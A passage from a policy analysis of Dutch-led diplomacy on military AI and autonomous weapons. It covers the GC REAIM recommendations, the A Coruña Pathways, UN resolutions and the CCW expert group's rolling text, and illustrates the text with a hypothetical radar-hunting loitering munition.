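The second principle is hard to reconcile with GC REAIM's warning elsewhere against passing risks down to end-users, who may be unable to fix flaws in a system, because "operators" normally means those end-users. An officer who receives a bad recommendation from badly tested software would bear ultimate responsibility for a mistake that others made years earlier. The third principle softens this by requiring her superiors to prepare her properly, but the commissioners do not say what happens if her superiors fail to do so.

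### Five recommendations and the text from A Coruña

Five months later, at the third summit, governments "took note" of the report in the Pathways to Action, which in diplomatic language means neither approval nor rejection. RSIS, the Singapore school, finds that they adopted two of the five core recommendations. Comparing the report with the Pathways to Action gives a slightly more favourable result.

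| Recommendation | In the Pathways to Action | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on law and ethics | Paragraphs 8 to 10 and 16 | Mostly |
| Agree, in binding form, that humans decide on using nuclear weapons | Nothing | No |
| Adopt national policies on responsibility, training and testing | Paragraphs 12 to 21 | Yes, as invitations |
| Set up a permanent dialogue | Paragraph 28 refers to "upcoming REAIM hosts" | Barely |
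| Build a central network of experts | Paragraph 24 promotes regional centres, knowledge hubs and contact lists | In part |

**Law and ethics.** The commissioners wanted states to turn general principles into detailed guidance, including on which uses of AI are unlawful. The Pathways affirm the law and adopt the idea of responsibility by design, but do not name any unlawful uses. RSIS counts this recommendation as adopted, which is fair for the principle but overstates how much of the detail was taken up.

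On nuclear weapons, the commissioners call in their heading for agreement "at a legally binding level", but in the text below it they would also accept national policy declarations. The International Court of Justice held in 1974, in a case about French nuclear tests, that a government can bind itself by a public declaration if it clearly intends to. Most policy declarations are not made with that intention, and the next government can withdraw them.

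GC REAIM adds that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all committed to human control. However, neither of the two documents it cites covers Russia. One is a joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the other is the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi. The recommendation is also narrow, because it concerns only the decision to authorise use. The commissioners think much of the danger arises earlier, in warning and communications systems that an enemy could deceive. A president who personally decided to launch because of a false alarm would still comply with their recommendation.

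The two texts agree most on national policies, specifically on training, testing, legal reviews and records. But the commissioners wanted policies that "guarantee" human responsibility, while the other text contains only an invitation, which can't guarantee it.

The commissioners proposed a permanent dialogue, with regular meetings and working groups, that would eventually be housed in an existing secretariat or at the UN. The Pathways assume further summits but provide no schedule, secretariat or budget. RSIS thinks states were wary of the cost of new institutions. That is plausible, but a large majority of states voted for a dialogue at the UN in October 2026, so they apparently did not oppose the idea itself.

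The commissioners wanted a permanent, central expert network to collect good practice, watch for new developments and advise states that lack specialists. The Commission had itself been a network of this kind, but it closed in the month it made the recommendation. RSIS is right that the Pathways lack a central network, but they do give several similar tasks to regional centres and contact lists.

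The commissioners' influence is easier to see in smaller passages. They had asked companies to address the design of human-machine interaction and user interfaces in "proactive ways", and paragraph 27 of REAIM's Pathways contains almost the same request. Pathways omits other ideas they had for companies, such as ways to track whether armed forces are repurposing a civilian AI system.

The commissioners had also offered states a middle way between a declaration and a treaty, in the form of a non-binding framework with a mechanism for checking progress. Their model was UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which comes with a method for assessing how ready each country is to apply it. The Pathways contain no such mechanism, which would have addressed the common criticism that nobody follows up on REAIM's texts.

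### What the regions asked for

In the first half of 2024, the Dutch and South Korean governments held consultations with local hosts in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and held an online round for Europe and North America. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote up the results in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*.

The first summit had concentrated on human responsibility and the risks of adopting AI too early. Governments in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia were often more concerned about armed groups and organised crime, and about lacking the specialists, data and equipment needed for any AI policy. Some of their armies also spend more time on border security or fighting traffickers than on war with another state. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so a soldier who helps the police is bound by the stricter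 limits of human rights law.

These concerns appear in the later texts. In the Seoul Blueprint, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, governments recognised that regions have different security concerns and are at different stages of adopting AI. They also stressed capacity-building, so that developing countries could participate fully in governance discussions. The A Coruña Pathways go further, mentioning "existing asymmetries" and calling for technology cooperation. They also warn that terrorist groups might tamper with military data.

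In the motion that started the Dutch effort, parliament asked for controls on the spread of new weapons. Helping a country acquire military AI is harder to reconcile with that motion than helping it join discussions about the technology. A country with an AI system is more dangerous if it can't test the system, so there is a case for sharing test methods and training. The case for sharing the systems themselves is much weaker, and the Pathways do not separate the two kinds of sharing.

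Between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, the Commission also used its meetings in Stellenbosch and Abu Dhabi to collect the views of local experts. At A Coruña, UNIDIR led further sessions on regional and industry engagement (UNIDIR, 2026).

### Three resolutions in three years

The third route was the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament. The Committee votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and then the full Assembly votes on them. Every year since 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea have proposed a resolution on military AI and its implications for international peace and security. The Assembly deals with lethal autonomous weapons in separate resolutions.

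The Assembly adopted the first text, resolution 79/239, on 24 December 2024, with 159 votes in favour and only Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others. His report followed in mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, calls it his "first-ever report" on the subject. The report gave governments that had never had a public position on military AI a reason to write one.

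According to a United Nations transcript, a Dutch diplomat introducing the second text said that its sponsors had worked with a core group of states from several regions and held open consultations. The Committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by a large majority. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the United States joined Russia in voting against it. The United States had supported the first resolution under the previous administration.

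That text became resolution 80/58 on 1 December. It ordered a three-day informal exchange in Geneva on the Secretary-General's conclusions, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and next steps. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the exchange only had to produce a "written factual summary" for the First Committee. Such a summary records what states said without committing them to it.

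The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. The agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2026), set aside the first session for establishing a shared starting point. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchange as the first such meeting under UN auspices, attended by states, campaign groups and other organisations.

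On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third Dutch and South Korean text, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. States are to meet in 2027 and 2028. The 171 votes were cast in the Committee and the 159 votes of 2024 in the full Assembly, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Still, American opposition has clearly not deterred many other states.

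Each resolution has asked for a little more than the one before. The first asked for written views, the second for three days of talks, and the third for a dialogue over two years. This patient diplomacy has kept a very large majority together, but none of the three resolutions starts negotiations on rules.

### What the UN adds and what it costs

Every UN member has a seat in the First Committee, including Russia, which has never been part of REAIM, and small states that rarely send anyone to a summit. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) therefore calls the UN process more formal and, for states, more inclusive. The General Assembly also decides by majority, whereas the expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so American and Russian opposition would have been enough to block a decision like resolution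 80/58 there.

The UN can also provide continuity, whereas a REAIM summit happens only if a government volunteers to host it. Vestner and Cleobury, writing for Just Security, think the Geneva exchange could lead to a single permanent forum for military AI and related issues, though they expect the many existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to make this difficult.

The main drawback of the UN route is the smaller role it gives companies, which build most of the technology. They take part in REAIM summits alongside officers and diplomats, whereas at the UN they can contribute but governments set the agenda and make the decisions. Attention is also limited at the UN, where the First Committee adopted 63 texts in 2025, according to the United Nations. And a resolution that needs the support of about 170 governments can't be very demanding. The Pathways go into far more detail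 on testing and records but have about a quarter as many supporters.

Some observers blame the UN process for the poor result in A Coruña. RSIS calls this misleading, because REAIM's co-chairs sponsored the resolutions to bring its ideas to more states. Whatever the sponsors intended, other governments may still treat REAIM and the UN process as alternatives. China voted for the 2025 resolution and, two months after the Assembly adopted it, declined to endorse the Pathways. The Netherlands has helped give governments an easy way to look constructive without accepting detailed recommendations.

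## Dutch diplomacy on autonomous weapons

While building REAIM, the foreign ministry also worked on autonomous weapons through the CCW, an older and more formal forum. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the CCW's expert group from 2024 to 2026. Under him the parties, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a common text. They did not agree to make it law, largely because of the forum's rules.

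### A group in which everyone has a veto

The CCW consists of a short general convention and a set of protocols. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon, and states join each one separately. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in war. It had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

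Governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the convention at informal meetings between 2014 and 2016. They then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party to the convention can take part, and despite the group's name, most of the speakers are diplomats. The Red Cross and campaign groups attend and comment, but only governments make decisions.

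The 128 parties decide by consensus. The chair proposes a wording, and it stands if no party objects. Each party can therefore veto the report and even the agenda. This favours governments that are content with existing law, because they lose nothing if the talks fail, while governments that want new rules have to keep removing whatever the others dislike.

Sceptical governments could decline to join a protocol, but they probably prefer to veto it because allies, courts and voters could use it as a standard for judging the weapons even of states outside it.

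### From human control to two tiers

The Dutch government took much of its position from two bodies that advise it, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law. Their joint report of October 2015, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching criteria set in advance, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it begins. The two bodies thought people could still have meaningful control over such a weapon, because people choose the kind of target, the place and the time before launch.

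The two councils therefore advised against a ban or a moratorium. They recommended strict legal reviews and a reassessment after five years, and the government accepted their advice in 2016. Their idea of control depends heavily on planning, which works well for a missile that flies for two minutes but less well for a weapon that searches for hours while people move beneath it.

In 2019 the Dutch government rejected fully autonomous weapons but opposed a treaty. In December 2021 its advisory councils published *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment*, which advised the government to seek an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for partially autonomous ones, and to invest in knowledge of the technology. The government broadly agreed the following year. In July 2022 the Netherlands joined Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden in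 proposing the ban and the rules to the expert group.

Under the two-tier approach, states prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate all others. Critics can fairly object that the first tier bans weapons that are already illegal. Supporters answer that a written ban would settle which weapons are illegal. The approach adds most to existing law if the first tier also covers weapons whose legality is disputed, such as those that target people, but governments disagree on whether it should.

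When the ministry closed the file on the Koopmans motion in 2023, it left the treaty question to the CCW.

### Pressure from New York

The UN General Assembly has adopted Austrian-led resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Netherlands voted for the first, resolution 78/241, which received 152 votes in favour, and for resolution 79/62 in 2024, which received 166. The second led to consultations in New York in May 2025 that were open to all UN members, including the many that have not joined the CCW. In den Bosch briefed the participants on his group's work, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

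In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations". The next draft resolution called on them to move to negotiations. The First Committee approved it on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria were among the countries that hosted conferences on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. At the Costa Rica meeting, Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty. The Netherlands hosted none of these conferences and put its effort into the talks in Geneva. The conferences and the Geneva talks probably helped each other, since a sceptical government has more reason to compromise in Geneva, where it has a veto, if the alternative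 is a forum where it has none. In September 2026 a Russian delegate called it counterproductive to discuss the subject outside Geneva.

### How the chair built the text

In November 2023, the parties instructed the group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. Elements are the building blocks of an agreement, short of a complete draft. The group was to do this "without prejudging its nature", so the result could lead to a treaty, a declaration or something in between.

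Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, dismissed the mandate in its *CCW Report*, arguing that after ten years of talks, nothing short of a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument was meaningful progress. The mandate did have one practical advantage, because it was the expert group's first to run for three years. The parties wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before their Review Conference in November 2026.

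In den Bosch described his method to a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and he held many informal consultations in between. In the first session of 2024, he listened to proposals. In the second, he put forward a rolling text that combined them, and from then on delegations argued over its wording. He said this moved them from political positioning to legal, military and technical questions.

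He revised the text often. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes full versions from November 2024 and May 2025, as well as new wording for individual parts issued during sessions. In September 2025 he issued two versions of the definition in two days.

Each part of the text was provisional. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This made it easier for governments to accept a sentence for the time being, but it also allowed any of them to reopen that sentence in the final week.

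Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to start. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 46 by the end of that year and 76 by 4 September 2026, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Much of the increase came in March 2026, when 26 more countries expressed support, some through a statement by the African Group. However, all 76 had backed versions from before the final cuts.

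### A radar hunter under the rolling text

Suppose an officer wants to open a gap in an enemy's air defences. She launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. She sets it to search an area of 20 by 10 kilometres for 90 minutes and to attack any radar whose signal matches a type on its stored list of military radars.

The December 2025 text defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The officer's munition meets this definition, even though she is aiming at equipment rather than people. She set its parameters, but the text specifies that this does not exclude a weapon.

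States may not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. If a munition confuses an air defence radar with a civilian airport's radar, an officer cannot lawfully use it where both may be operating. A state should not make, buy or transfer a weapon that it could never use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

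If the munition passes these tests, the second tier applies. The text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- They prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
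- They make sure that they can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- They keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The officer's orders cover most of this. She has fixed the area, the time and the type of target, and one munition can make only one attack. If she launched fifty, she would also need a limit on how many radars they could strike. The munition should fall harmlessly or disable itself after 90 minutes, and it must not add a signal to its list because that signal resembles the others.

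The difficulty comes in minute 80, when a mobile radar stops beside a school and switches on. The munition can detect the radar's signal but not the school. Before launch, the officer has to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain for every place in the area where a radar might appear. She can do this in open desert, but probably not over a town unless she keeps a radio link and watches, or reduces the area and the time until the assessment becomes manageable. The rolling text identifies the right things to limit but gives no figures, so two armies could apply it honestly and set very different limits.

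### When the software changes

Lawyers should review a weapon before it is used. Since 1978 the Dutch defence ministry has had an advisory committee on international law and conventional weapons, which examines new weapons and advises the minister. Many states have no such procedure. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a paper on weapons reviews to the expert group to encourage other states to set up review procedures.

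A review suits a weapon that stays the same, such as a shell, because the committee's findings on its range, fragments and accuracy will hold for later shells of the same type. But engineers may update the radar-hunting munition's signal list every month. If they retrain the program that recognises signals, it may get better at detecting one type of radar and unintentionally worse at another. The munition would look the same, but the evidence used to approve it would be out of date.

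Under the December 2025 text, states should review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, or the weapon's expected effects. This is a sensible compromise. Reviewing every update from scratch would be slow and might leave soldiers with older, less accurate software in the middle of a war, while reviewing none would make the first approval almost meaningless. But somebody still has to decide which changes are significant, and the engineers who know an update best may have little interest in delaying it.

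### What the final week cost

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen announced the result the next day and called it an important step in regulating autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) noted that the document was not binding, but that diplomats and experts saw it as the most substantial progress in over a decade.

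The rule on reviewing changes was dropped. At the September meeting, the French delegate listed it among the missing elements, along with limits on a system altering its own mission parameters, technical detail on testing, and the practical side of accountability. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The cuts removed the two provisions that would have applied most directly to changes in the radar hunter's software.

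In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, written for HCSS, Willemsen (2026) argues for continuous reviews of modified systems and finds that the report places few direct duties on the companies that develop autonomous weapons.

Two other omissions matter more to the Red Cross. Governments had widely supported a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the final document does not include it. The document also does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. In the Red Cross's view, the group mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law because it could not agree on specific prohibitions and restrictions.

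The definition also changed to exclude a weapon if the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the moment of attack. It still covers the radar-hunting munition, because the officer chose neither. It would exclude the same munition if she sent it against one known radar at noon. This distinction is reasonable because a human has made the most important decision in the second case.

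Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It did not name them, but Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. In den Bosch answered critics more gently, saying that "this is not a loss" and that every delegation had made difficult concessions.

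He has a point, but the report still calls on states to limit a weapon's targets and the time and area in which it operates, to be able to stop it where feasible, and to guard against automation bias. It also states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

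### Two more years

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. After the parties endorsed the elements, they had to decide what the group should do with them, and the proposals differed widely.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
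| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument of unspecified legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

Under the decision, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail, the group is to write an instrument by consensus, setting out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement it. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group will also examine whether the law needs further development. Its 2028 report is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group has thus moved from collecting elements to drafting the document, but the main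 disagreement remains.

The American delegation argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. The point about updating is the strongest, though a protocol can also provide for regular revision. The parties had just endorsed a set of non-binding elements, so a second non-binding document would need to be much more specific to be worth years of work.

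Russia told the September meeting that existing law was enough, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. In November it objected to the rules of procedure, forcing the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, published in The News International (2026). The parties never adopted those rules or an agenda.

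European governments were divided over how hard to push. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol within a year. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. France was open to a negotiating mandate but equally ready to accept less, while the United Kingdom stressed preserving the consensus. The Netherlands did not join the proposal by Belgium and six others. This may reflect its role as chair more than its preferences, since a chair who takes sides quickly loses the other side's trust. The French delegate noted that the structure of the elements still follows the Dutch two-tier approach.

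Reuters estimated that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar figure for the middle of the conference. Van Rooijen said the delay put "civilians and humanity at risk". The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, but saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement.

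Some observers and former officers want states to consider a new process outside the CCW, while Panama has pointed to a possible route inside it. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, and 70 of the 128 have already said they are ready to negotiate. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention itself, by consensus.

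In den Bosch described himself in September as the outgoing chair, so someone else will probably lead the group when it meets again on 1 March 2027.
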